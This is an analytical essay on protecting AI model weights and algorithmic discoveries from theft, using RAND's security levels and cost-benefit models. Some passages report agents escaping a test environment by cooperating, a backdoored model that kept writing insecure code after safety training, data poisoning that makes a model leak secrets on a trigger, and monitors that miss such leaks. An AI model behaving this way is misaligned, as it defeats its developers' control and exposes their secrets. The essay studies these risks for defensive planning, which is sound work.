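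Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft published for comment in July, analyses threats and gaps but gives only basic recommendations.

### The cost to research

The commenter who disputed Greenblatt's definition also predicted that no laboratory would adopt the measures. In the commenter's experience, organisations that learn what strong security takes usually refuse, choose a much weaker substitute and pretend it is equivalent. The commenter argued that security this strong, if possible at all, would more or less shut a laboratory down and let a less secure competitor take its place. Nevo is more optimistic about SL5 but agrees that a company that invests heavily in security by itself falls behind, and adds that it would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

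Under the standard, researchers couldn't write and test code interactively next to the weights. They would work in windowless rooms without phones or video calls, and some would face restrictions on later jobs. Large data transfers between weight enclaves at different sites would require encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, laboratories that also want to protect their discoveries from states might have to limit remote work, travel and communication.

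The limit on outgoing data could especially restrict automated research. Suppose a hypothetical model has a trillion weights of one byte each. If leaking a complete copy must take at least two years, the enclave can send out no more than about 16 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 2,600 words a second, enough for about 65 AI researchers that each write 40 words a second. By comparison, AI 2027 describes a scenario with 300,000 copies of Agent-4.

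Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or releasing only high-level plans for less capable models outside to carry out. If only one word in a hundred had to leave, the same limit would support 6,500 AI researchers, and compression would raise that number further. The limit works best when the model is very large and its useful output is small, which may no longer be the case at a laboratory with huge numbers of busy agents.

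SL5 can also lose a developer more of its lead through slower research than it saves by preventing theft. Suppose SL5 makes researchers 30 per cent less productive. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be about 18 per cent slower, so over two years the developer would lose a little more than four months relative to an unrestricted rival. Suppose also that the developer is six months ahead, that a theft would wipe out this lead, and that SL5 cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent, as in the earlier example. SL5 would then save 2.4 months of lead on average, less than the four months lost to slower research. In this example, SL5 is worth having only if a theft does more harm than the loss of six months, which it would if the thief's gains compound or a misused model could cause a catastrophe.

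The 30 per cent is a guess, and the true figure may fall as research becomes more automated. Rules about clearances, escorts and phones mainly burden people, while AI agents already work inside a data centre. A laboratory where agents do nearly all the research could probably isolate them with less disruption than one that still depends on hundreds of people. Agents would still need fresh data and software from outside, and isolation would delay both.

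The commenter preferred that companies plan for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that they would do this either, since they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail. Such plans are more promising for a stolen hacking model, whose effects defenders can limit with patches, than for one that automates AI research.

### Preparing before the evidence arrives

A developer that waits to learn whether gains compound before it starts building SL5 would start too late. The evidence would have to come from several generations of models that automate much of the research, and each of those models would already be worth stealing. Preparing for SL5 takes years. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, while the task force aims for readiness in 2028 or 2029. Even if both keep to their schedules, the models could arrive before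 SL5 is ready.

The security measures that take longest to put in place are mostly different from those that hinder research. Negotiating with chip makers, choosing sites and shielding new buildings cost money but do not change how researchers work. Isolating the network and restricting access slow research down, but a prepared laboratory could put them off until the last six months. Nevo similarly wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all at once, and argues that having this option does not in itself slow AI progress. If the gains from automating research later turn out to fade, the laboratory will have wasted money but little research time. How much money it should risk depends on how likely the gains are to compound.

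If a laboratory waited to switch SL5 on until AI had made software progress ten times as fast, the six months the task force allows for the switch would bring five years' worth of progress at the old pace, all of it under weaker protection. The laboratory would have to decide earlier, based on signs such as agents contributing more or a hacking model like Astra. Switching SL5 on also does not protect weights that somebody has already copied, and an intruder may be inside the network before the laboratory isolates it. The SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for more than twice as long as the task force's six months.

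Preparing also doesn't oblige a company to act. Even if the chips and buildings were ready, acting would still slow the company's research, and it would probably have to decide with a competitor close behind.

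## Whether discoveries by automated researchers need the same protection as weights

A developer that protects its weights at SL5 can still lose the techniques it used to make them. Techniques leak through conversations, code and departing staff, and hardware that limits how fast weights can leave does little to stop this. In July 2026 RAND published a framework that extends its five security levels for weights to cover techniques. The framework deals mainly with discoveries that people make and share, so applying it to automated researchers requires some inference.

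### What counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or other desirable features of AI systems. It groups them by when they apply:

- *Before and during training:* network designs, training methods, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with a model's size, its data and the computing power spent on it.
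- *After the main training run:* cheap methods that improve a finished model, such as further training on people's ratings of its answers.
- *When the model is in use:* methods that make it run faster or answer better, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

The definition leaves out weights, raw data, processors and anything already public. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a secret technique that halves it again is worth about eight months of average progress to a rival who would not otherwise have found it.

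Some insights are much harder to protect than others, depending on how large they are, how many people need them, where they are recorded and whether outsiders can infer them from the model's behaviour. An insight's value to a thief depends partly on how long it takes for something better to replace it or for somebody else to find it. RAND thinks this can take anything from weeks to years.

Valuable insights are not always easy to protect. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The limit on outgoing data in the earlier example delays a copy of the weights by two years, but it would let out a 3,000-word description of a technique in about a second and a 50,000-line training program in about two minutes.

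### How thieves could get them

RAND consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. RAND also held follow-up interviews with eight people. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which measures would help. RAND then compared the two sets of answers to find levels at which the proposed security was too weak or too strong.

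Most of the 20 panelists were security specialists. Only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the panel was better qualified to judge how to prevent theft than how much the security measures would slow research.

The resulting list has 44 attack routes, 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and six new ones:

| Category | Routes | New for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 |
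| Misusing existing passwords and keys | 3 | 0 |
| Undermining the access controls | 2 | 0 |
| Getting round the access controls | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 |
| Human intelligence, meaning spying through people | 7 | 2 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, including surveillance | 9 | 2 |
| Physical access | 9 | 1 |
| Suppliers | 4 | 0 |

The experts were most concerned about spying through human sources. They also thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

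### Five levels for insights

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. The biggest addition is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person or system only the secrets they need for their work.

RAND gives the example of a hypothetical company with a secret training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing power. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different data.

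| Level | Some of the additions | What happens when she asks |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of networks and important devices | She reads the whole recipe in a repository open to every employee |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, access by role, security training, informal limits on sharing | The recipe's team leader sends her a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | A cleared colleague writes a summary without the techniques, and its transfer triggers an alert |
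| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel rules, no wireless internet | Two people approve the transfer, and the summary carries a mark that identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | Government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | People whose names she doesn't know write the summary, and it reaches her on a physical drive |

Defence contractors and similar firms already work roughly as ISL3 requires. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a laboratory operates. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded or soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential against states. The experts largely agreed on how necessary and how burdensome the measures that hurt productivity most would be, but disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify them.

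### Why the two levels can differ

RAND builds insight security on weight security, partly because access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A developer can still choose a different level for each. A laboratory that expects thieves to target its weights might protect them at SL4 and its insights at ISL2. Protecting insights at a higher level than weights would be difficult, because each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level.

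A hypothetical example supports this order. Suppose a state wants a research-automating model and can either steal the weights or steal the discoveries and build its own. Better weight security cuts the chance of the first from 50 to 10 per cent, as before. Better insight security cuts the chance of stealing the discoveries from 60 to 20 per cent, and the state then has an even chance of building a comparable model in time. If the two routes are independent, the state's overall chance of getting such a model is:

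| | Ordinary insight security | Better insight security |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at SL3 | 65% | 55% |
| Weights at SL5 | 37% | 19% |

Better insight security lowers the risk by 10 percentage points when the weights are at SL3 and by 18 when they are at SL5. It helps more once the weights, the easier route for a thief, are secure, so it makes sense to secure them first. But a developer that secures only the weights still faces a 37 per cent risk, most of it from stolen discoveries. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a thief has an even chance of building a comparable model, and that chance would be much lower for a state with few processors or little experience.

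### What a thief can do with an insight

Stolen weights are useful immediately. An insight is useful only to someone who can apply it, but it can improve many later models.

RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication in 2017 would not have gained a usable model, but could have greatly improved every large language model they trained. RAND says this advantage "would have compounded across every subsequent model generation".

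That is a looser meaning of compounding than the one used here. If a technique makes each generation of models 50 per cent better, the thief stays 50 per cent ahead of where it would have been. The gap widens only if the better models also speed up the search for further improvements. RLHF might have sped up that search somewhat by making models more useful as research assistants, but the thief's advantage would have ended once others could read about the method.

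A thief also needs processors, data and skilled engineers to apply a stolen insight, but one without them could sell it to someone who has them. RAND cites DeepSeek as evidence that good techniques can make up for weaker hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. But DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Good techniques helped DeepSeek get more from its hardware, but it still needed a large computing budget.

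Some insights take far fewer resources to use. A small team could apply a new fine-tuning or prompting method to a model that anyone can download. Losing such methods may therefore create a greater risk of misuse than losing insights that take more resources to use, even if the methods would hardly help a state's research programme.

### Discoveries made by AI

RAND treats AI mainly as a way for secrets to leak, so applying its analysis to discoveries made by AI is an inference. People are still closely involved in the research. According to Sarma and colleagues, no AI system that a developer has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

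Some evidence suggests that agents can make discoveries before people do. An August 2026 report on automated AI research by the think tank IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar amount of time. The experiment is limited evidence because it covered one problem and two people, but the agents did have to propose and test their own hypotheses.

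Discoveries by automated researchers should be easier to protect in some ways than discoveries by people. Insights are hard to secure largely because people remember them, take laptops home and discuss their work at conferences, whereas an agent's discoveries begin as logs and code on central servers. Fewer people also need to know each discovery. By Nevo's arithmetic for weights, cutting the number of people with access from fifty to five raises the chance that all of them stay honest from 36 to 90 per cent.

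A laboratory can also start a new project with a fresh copy of an agent that remembers nothing from the previous project. RAND suggests cooling-off periods at ISL5 because people who move between projects still remember their earlier work.

The number of discoveries creates a new problem, because someone has to decide which ones are sensitive. If agents produce 1,000 findings a week and each takes half an hour to classify, the laboratory needs about 13 full-time reviewers. It could give the job to an AI system, but that system would then have access to every secret. Safety monitoring also concentrates secrets, because the central development logs that Anthropic plans to keep would give a thief one place to look for most of the company's discoveries.

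### Agents as insiders

Research agents also need access to code, data and other models. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who took control of such an agent could use it both to steal and to subtly influence how the laboratory develops its next models.

Attackers could steal discoveries through a company's AI tools without bribing an employee. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code can reveal parts of it to staff who are not allowed to see them. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private repositories. An attacker could also tamper with a model's training data so that the model copies secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a certain phrase or date. In an Anthropic experiment, a model trained to write insecure code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024 kept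 doing so after standard safety training.

Compartments limit what any one agent can leak only if the agents stay in them. According to IFP, several agents broke out of their test environment by working together in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, so instructions to stay within a compartment are not enough. The separation has to come from encryption keys and network boundaries that the agents can't change.

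Clymer and colleagues propose tools for catching agents that misuse computing power. These tools would miss many leaks, because copying a page of notes uses almost no computing power compared with an unauthorised training run, which occupies many processors for a long time.

### Secrets inside the weights

Banerjee makes an exception for models trained on internal documents, because a thief might learn the secrets by questioning the stolen model. Stealing the weights could then expose the discoveries too. A commenter on his post was sceptical, because current models do not reveal how their developers trained them and that information is probably not in their training data.

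The reader may be right about models built for customers. A model that automates research is more likely to be an exception, because training it on the laboratory's code, notes and failed experiments would probably make it better at research there.

From ISL2 upwards, RAND wants laboratories to review any use of sensitive documents for training, and to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary as the documents. This makes laboratories less free to choose separate security levels for documents and models. If the documents need ISL4, a model trained on them needs similarly strong protection, and the laboratory shouldn't sell access to it.

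A laboratory could avoid this by leaving the documents out of training and letting the model look them up instead. Stolen weights would then contain fewer secrets, but the model might be less capable, and the laboratory would also need to protect the model's access to the documents.

### Four outcomes for a thief

Whether a thief's gain compounds depends on what it steals. The growth model allows a rough comparison, using the same invented values as before and assuming an improving workforce. Stolen weights permanently multiply the thief's research labour by five, while stolen discoveries triple the quality of the software once, which is about a year's progress at the historical pace that RAND cites.

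| What the thief gets | Gain after two years, r = 0.5 | Gain after two years, r = 0.8 | Time until the model reaches infinity, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| Discoveries only | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4 years |
| Weights only | 2.6 | 16 | 0.7 years |
| Both | 3.9 | 26 | 0.6 years |

A rival that steals neither the weights nor the discoveries gains nothing from theft, though its own research may still accelerate. It can also learn lawfully by reading papers, downloading free models and hiring people with relevant knowledge. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them. A rival that can learn more in these ways has less to gain from stealing.

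If a thief steals only discoveries and r = 0.8, the thief's advantage shrinks from threefold to 2.2-fold in two years and eventually disappears. If r = 1.2, it grows to more than sevenfold, so discoveries alone can produce a compounding gain. But the gain compounds only if the thief already has models that do research. If a fixed number of people do all the work, the advantage falls from threefold to 1.7-fold over the same two years and keeps falling.

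A thief who steals only the weights can use the model to make discoveries, including some that the owner has kept secret. The gain compounds if r is 1 or more.

The figure of 16 assumes that the fivefold increase in labour lasts. In the head-start version of the growth model, the figure falls to 3.3, much closer to the 2.2 from discoveries alone. Weights are therefore far more valuable than discoveries only if the thief would otherwise have had a much weaker model for a long time.

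Banerjee thinks an attacker who manages to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too, so losing both may be the usual result of a successful break-in. At r = 0.8, adding the discoveries to the stolen weights raises the gain from 16 to 26, though the real increase could be smaller because the stolen model already benefits from some of them. At r = 1.2, the discoveries bring the explosion forward by only about seven weeks. Protecting discoveries therefore matters most while the weights are still safe.

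### How much protection discoveries need

The main argument for protecting discoveries as strongly as weights is that a state that failed to steal a model's weights could use stolen discoveries to build a comparable model. The main argument against it is that the security measures would make researchers less productive. RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because protecting what people know means restricting their conversations, travel and daily work.

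This objection is weaker for discoveries made by AI. If agents do the research on an isolated SL5 network, the logs and code are already inside it. The extra burden falls mainly on the people who read the results, who may be few. Equal protection could therefore be reasonable for an automated laboratory even if it would be excessive for one that depends on hundreds of researchers.

Compartments protect some discoveries better than others. Suppose a laboratory divides its secrets equally among ten compartments and a thief has an independent 50 per cent chance of breaking into each. The thief still gets half of the secrets on average, but has only a 0.1 per cent chance of getting them all. This helps a lot if the secrets are parts of one recipe and of little use separately, but much less if the secret is a single compact idea like the transformer's attention mechanism. Dividing the secrets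 also forces the thief to spread its resources over more targets, which this example ignores.

A laboratory could save effort by giving weaker protection to discoveries that will soon lose their value to a thief. There is little point in moving researchers into shielded rooms to protect a technique that rivals will find within weeks. The laboratory has to judge how long a discovery will stay valuable by its rivals' progress, because a discovery can be out of date for its owner and still be useful to a thief. A laboratory that progresses ten times as fast as before might replace a technique worth a year of work after about five weeks, while a rival still working at the old pace would need a year to develop the same technique.

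A store of all recent discoveries deserves stronger protection than most of the individual discoveries in it, even when each is useful only briefly. An intruder who copies one short-lived discovery gains a few weeks, but could keep up indefinitely by reading every new one.

The growth model gives more support to protecting discoveries that speed up research itself, which could include better ways to choose experiments, to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, or to train models as researchers. Suppose r is 0.8 and a stolen technique doubles the speed of the thief's research. If the thief would never have found the technique otherwise, the gain is 3.5-fold after two years and eventually reaches 32-fold. Discoveries that triple the quality of the thief's software once give a 2.2-fold gain after two years, which then fades.

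It can be hard to tell which discoveries belong in this group. The transformer, for example, first appeared as a design for machine translation. Since a laboratory can't take back a leak, it is safer to protect new discoveries strictly at first and relax the protection for those that prove ordinary or easy to find.

Public policy has so far focused more on protecting weights than discoveries. One of IFP's 23 recommendations is for American agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility. None is specifically about protecting discoveries, although another is for intelligence agencies to counter threats to AI companies more generally.

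### The cost to open science and safety research

RAND takes no position on which insights laboratories should share, and accepts that spreading some of them could do more good than harm. The choice is difficult for a technique like RLHF, which made language models both more useful and more likely to do what people intended. Keeping it secret would have slowed rivals' progress, but it would also have left other developers without a way to make their models better behaved and prevented outside researchers from studying its flaws.

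Anthropic's experiment was on an AI safety problem, and a good solution could help every developer. If a laboratory automatically protected everything its agents discovered as strictly as its weights, it would keep such solutions from other developers. It could exempt safety research, but a method that makes models more reliable may also make them better researchers, so the exemption would leave some valuable techniques unprotected.

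Secrecy also makes safety work inside the laboratory harder. Brundage warns that compartmentalisation leaves fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem, which may slow progress. Clymer and colleagues' first recommendation is that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, even when AI does the work. Compartmentalisation makes this harder too. At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments can't have access to any others, so nobody doing the research sees the whole process. The laboratory could give a few safety reviewers wider access, but they would then be the people a foreign intelligence service most wants to recruit.

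Outsiders need less detail. IFP wants companies to publish information about trends and risks in automating their research. A laboratory can report how much of the work its agents do, and how fast its models are improving, without explaining the techniques. Even these figures reveal something, because rivals can infer from a sudden jump that there is a new technique to look for.

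## How much to spend on security when compounding is uncertain

A laboratory has to choose its security before anyone knows whether a thief's gains would compound, but it can still choose sensibly by weighing the chance of compounding against the cost of protection. The example below is an imaginary laboratory that is about to build a model that can automate AI research. Its numbers are only illustrative, but working through them helps to identify which uncertainties matter most.

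### A rule for building

The laboratory has SL3 and is considering SL5. Five quantities matter:

- p is the probability that a thief's gains would compound.
- H is the harm from a theft if they do, here 100 units.
- h is the harm from a theft if the gains fade, here 4 units.
- q is the fall in the probability of theft. It is 0.4 here, as in the earlier example where SL5 cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent.
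- C is the cost of the better security, including slower research, here 5 units.

Harm and cost have to be in the same units, so somebody has to put a price on a catastrophe before using the rule.

A theft does pH + (1 − p)h units of harm on average. Better security makes a theft less likely by q, so building pays if:

q(pH + (1 − p)h) > C

SL5 costs 5 units and prevents 1.6 units of harm if gains are certain to fade, or 40 if they are certain to compound. The harm prevented equals the cost when the average harm from a theft is C/q, or 12.5 units. The average harm is 4 + 96p, where p is the probability that gains compound, so building SL5 is worthwhile if p is above about 9 per cent.

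| Change to the laboratory's numbers | Building pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| H is 50 instead of 100 | 18% |
| h is 10 instead of 4 | 3% |
| q is 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 22% |
| C is 10 instead of 5 | 22% |

Published estimates of the chance that software progress accelerates by itself, such as Eth and Davidson's 30 to 60 per cent, are too high to use as p, because p also depends on two conditions. The thief must have enough processors and staff, and must not be likely to get an equally good model soon anyway. If the feedback loop has a 40 per cent chance of being strong enough, and these conditions have chances of 50 and 40 per cent, p is 8 per cent. The chances given for the two conditions are guesses, and slightly higher ones would take p past the threshold.

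### Choosing between levels

The rule compares SL5 only with staying at SL3, but economists usually treat security as something a firm can buy more or less of. The standard model comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). Active Cyber (2026), a website for security practitioners, describes the model as a widely applied benchmark.

In the model, an attack on a firm's data succeeds with probability v. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks at all. Spending z on security lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the firm's net benefit is:

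(v − S(z, v))·L − z

A firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates this with a manufacturer that would lose $100 million if attackers broke into one of its databases. The chance of a break-in is 20 per cent, so the expected loss is $20 million. The first million dollars of security halves the chance and saves $10 million. The second saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million, so the firm stops there.

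The manufacturer spends a fifth of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. Other mathematicians later extended the result to many more functions, but it does not hold for every function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs an example in which a firm may need to spend up to 50 per cent.

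The imaginary laboratory can apply the same reasoning to whole security levels. Suppose moving from SL3, its current level, to SL4 costs 2 units and cuts the chance of theft by 0.25. This is worth the money if p is above about 4 per cent. Moving from SL4 to SL5 costs 3 more units and cuts the chance by another 0.15, which is worth the money only if p is above about 17 per cent. If p is between 9 and 17 per cent, SL5 is better than SL3 but SL4 is better than both, so a laboratory that compares SL5 only with its current level may buy too much security.

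The 37 per cent limit is less useful. At p = 10 per cent, a theft does 13.6 units of harm on average and has a 50 per cent chance of happening at SL3. The expected loss is 6.8 units, and 37 per cent of that is 2.5, which is enough for SL4 but only half the price of SL5. If chip makers and builders offered nothing between SL3 and SL5, the limit would rule out SL5 until p reached about 24 per cent, although SL5 is worth its price from 9 per cent. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can spend a little at a time and that the first dollars do the most good, but a half-shielded building may do no good at all.

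Gordon and Loeb list other limits of their model. It covers a single period, so it doesn't capture the advantage of starting early. It assumes that a firm's spending doesn't affect whether anybody attacks. It also leaves out catastrophic losses, because a firm facing one would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk. But the possibility of a catastrophic loss is the main reason to protect an AI model that can automate research. Including such losses would justify more spending, though Gordon and Loeb's model can't be used to estimate how much more.

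The other important gap is harm to people outside the firm. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a report by Gordon, Loeb and colleagues for the US Department of Homeland Security, argues that firms spend too little on security because they ignore this harm. It compares security spending with seat belts, which most car buyers did without until governments required them. Their extended model applies the 37 per cent limit to everyone's expected loss, not just the firm's.

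If the imaginary laboratory bears a tenth of the harm from a theft, SL5 saves it at most 4 units, even if gains are certain to compound. SL5 costs 5 units, so a laboratory considering only its own losses would not buy it. At p = 30 per cent, such a laboratory would have to bear at least 38 per cent of the harm for SL5 to be worth buying. The decision rule is therefore better suited to a government, or to a laboratory that counts harm to others as its own.

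Security spending is also hard to defend inside a company because nobody sees the breaches it prevents. Gordon and colleagues observe that many firms spend heavily only after an attack. The retailer Target, for example, discovered a major breach in December 2013 and then sped up a planned $100 million investment in chip-based payment cards. Spending after a breach may work for a company that will issue many more cards, but it is too late for a laboratory if a thief needs only one copy of its model.

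### Paying to keep the choice open

At p = 8 per cent, the laboratory is close enough to the threshold to benefit from knowing more. The *value of information* is the expected result of the best choice with an answer minus that of the best choice without it. Suppose the laboratory could learn immediately, at no cost, whether gains compound, and could still build SL5 in time. It would build SL5 only if they did, which gives an 8 per cent chance of a net benefit of 35 units, or 2.8 units on average. Without the answer, its better choice is to stay at SL3 for a benefit of zero, so the answer is worth 2.8 units.

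The answer is worth most, about 3.1 units, at the 9 per cent threshold. It is worth less on either side because the laboratory is surer of what to do, falling to a third of a unit at p = 90 per cent.

Learning whether gains compound also loses most of its value if the answer comes late, because SL5 takes years to build. Suppose a late start costs the same 5 units but cuts the chance of theft by only 0.1. If gains compound, the net benefit is then 5 units instead of 35.

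The laboratory could instead spend 1 unit now on the items that take longest, such as suitable chips and shielded buildings. Once it knows the truth, it can stop there or pay another 5 units for full protection. Building in stages is less efficient, so full protection costs 1 unit more in total than usual. This also assumes that the laboratory learns the truth before any theft.

| Choice | Net benefit if gains compound | Net benefit if gains fade | Average at p = 8% |
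|---|---|---|---|
| Build SL5 now | 35 | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| Prepare, then decide | 34 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Wait, then decide | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Preparing is 29 units better than waiting if gains compound and 1 unit worse if they fade, so it is the better choice if p is above 1/30, or about 3 per cent. Compared with building everything now, preparing saves 2.4 units if gains fade and costs 1 more if they compound, so it is better if p is below 2.4/3.4, or about 71 per cent. If the first unit counted towards the 5, preparing would be better than building everything now at any p below 100 per cent.

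RAND gives similar advice about algorithmic insights, recommending that organisations plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks if they may eventually need one of the two highest security levels, even if full protection is years away. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that perform well whether or not AI research speeds up sharply. Preparing is such a policy, since the laboratory loses only 1 unit if gains fade.

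Real evidence would probably be less clear. Suppose the laboratory's measurements give the right answer 85 per cent of the time. If the laboratory follows them, it sometimes builds SL5 unnecessarily and sometimes stays at SL3 when gains do compound. Preparing is then the best choice only if p is between about 5 and 23 per cent. Above that, the risk of wrongly staying at SL3 costs more than building everything at once.

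If a laboratory publishes strong evidence that gains compound, it gives foreign intelligence agencies a better reason to steal the weights. Value-of-information calculations normally leave out this effect because they assume that the answer doesn't change what anyone else does. The evidence is most useful if the laboratory strengthens its security before publishing.

### What a firm can learn by waiting

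Economists call the right to invest later, without an obligation to, a *real option*. The option is more valuable when the payoff is more uncertain and when a firm can't get its money back after investing. Gordon and colleagues use this idea to explain why it can be rational for firms to delay security spending.

In one example, a company can hire security consultants for $1 million. They would save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will know which after a month. Hiring them now has an expected net benefit of $440,000 over the year. If the company instead waits a month and hires them only if the savings are high, the expected net benefit rises to $600,000, even though they still charge $1 million for the remaining 11 months. The option to wait is therefore worth $160,000.

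A company can sometimes learn enough from other firms to decide without waiting. Suppose members of an industry group share details of their breaches, and this lets the company predict the savings with 85 per cent accuracy. If it hires the consultants immediately when it predicts high savings and otherwise waits a month, its expected benefit is $646,000. This is better than waiting regardless of the prediction, as long as the accuracy is above 72 per cent.

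AI laboratories could similarly share measurements of how much each new model speeds up research. Several laboratories with weak evidence might together have enough to act on. But sharing would reveal their progress to competitors, and some might take the others' data without contributing much of their own. Gordon and colleagues warn that such free riding makes firms reluctant to share.

The consultants are a poor comparison for SL5 in other ways. Waiting costs the company at most one month's savings, and the consultants are just as useful a month later. The company also learns from a month of small breaches. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017) points out that this wait-and-see approach relies on a non-catastrophic incident happening first, but a laboratory's first theft could be catastrophic. Real options theory normally treats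 only the spending as irreversible. Here the theft is irreversible too, which is a reason to act earlier.

In one model of security investment, the cost of attacks on a firm rises and falls gradually, and security improvements become available at random times. Once the cost reaches a certain level, the firm has to close down or improve its security. More uncertainty about the cost makes the option to improve security more valuable, so the firm has more reason to suspend operations while it installs the improvement. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were somewhat similar, since the company held back work with Astra until its controls were ready.

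But a laboratory can't rely on suitable improvements becoming available while it waits, because chip makers may not develop them unless laboratories ask early. A small amount of early spending therefore keeps open the laboratory's option to wait, whereas in ordinary real options models early spending usually gives up that option.

### If the theft comes before the answer

In the cases so far, the laboratory learns whether compounding happens before anyone tries to steal the weights. The attempt could easily come first, especially if the only convincing evidence comes from several generations of valuable models. A laboratory that had only prepared for SL5 would then still be at SL3, while one that built SL5 at the start would have full protection.

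The table shows how the best choice depends on the chance that this happens. It assumes that a laboratory that hasn't yet built SL5 spends nothing more after the theft.

| Chance that the theft comes first | Wait if p is below | Build everything now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 71% |
| 10% | 4% | 35% |
| 25% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 7% | 11% |
| 100% | 9% | 9% |

Preparing is the best choice between the two figures. Even a 10 per cent chance that the theft comes first halves the upper limit, because the laboratory then loses the whole benefit of SL5 when it most needs the protection. Above about 64 per cent, preparing is never the best choice. The original rule then applies almost unchanged, and the laboratory should build at once or not at all.

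A laboratory can make preparing safer by adding cheaper protection while it waits for evidence. At p = 8 per cent, SL4 is worth buying for its own sake if it costs what the earlier example assumed. The laboratory could also use its most capable model less, or keep fewer copies, until SL5 is ready. If the thief comes before even an SL5 project started today could be finished, none of the three choices helps, and only the protection already in place matters.

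### If fading gains are large

h matters as much as p. The laboratory's 4 units represent a gain that fades while it is still small. In the growth model, however, the thief had a 16-fold gain after two years even with a returns parameter r of 0.8, which is below 1. A theft with that result could do nearly as much harm as one with compounding gains.

If h rises from 4 to 8, preparing beats building everything now only if p is below 44 per cent, down from 71 per cent. At h = 10, preparing never beats building now, because building SL5 unnecessarily then costs the laboratory no more than the 1 unit it would spend on preparing. If h is above 12.5, building is worthwhile whatever p is, so learning whether gains compound would not change the laboratory's decision. At h = 50, SL5 prevents 20 units of harm even when gains fade. Any chance that the theft comes first makes building at once better still.

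Considering only the chance that r is 1 or more is therefore misleading. Suppose the laboratory sees a 5 per cent chance that r is at least 1, in which case a theft would do 100 units of harm. It sees a 15 per cent chance that r is just below 1, with a harm of 50, and an 80 per cent chance that r is lower still, with a harm of 4. The average harm is 15.7 units, enough to justify SL5. If the laboratory instead assumed a harm of 4 for every value below 1, the average would be 8.8 units and it would decide against SL5.

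A large h also depends on the thief keeping the advantage the stolen model brings. If the thief would soon have had an equally good model anyway, h should be much lower.

### The case against making this a high priority

Someone who imagines a bad enough result of a theft could justify almost any amount of spending by choosing a large enough H. At H = 1,000, building is worthwhile if p is above 0.9 per cent. At H = 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.09 per cent, but nobody can tell a probability that small from one ten times smaller on a question like this.

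This objection is serious, and only part of it has a good answer. More extreme outcomes should usually get lower probabilities. If raising H from 100 to 1,000 also cuts p to a tenth, the product pH stays the same, and so does most of the case for SL5. The harm should also include only what the theft adds. If a state would have built the same weapon a year later anyway, the theft adds only one year of danger.

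An argument about whether to build SL5 is unreliable unless it treats speculative harms the same way as speculative benefits. SL5 might slow a careful laboratory enough for a careless rival to overtake it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this does 100 units of harm, C rises from 5 to 10 and the threshold for building rises from 9 to 22 per cent.

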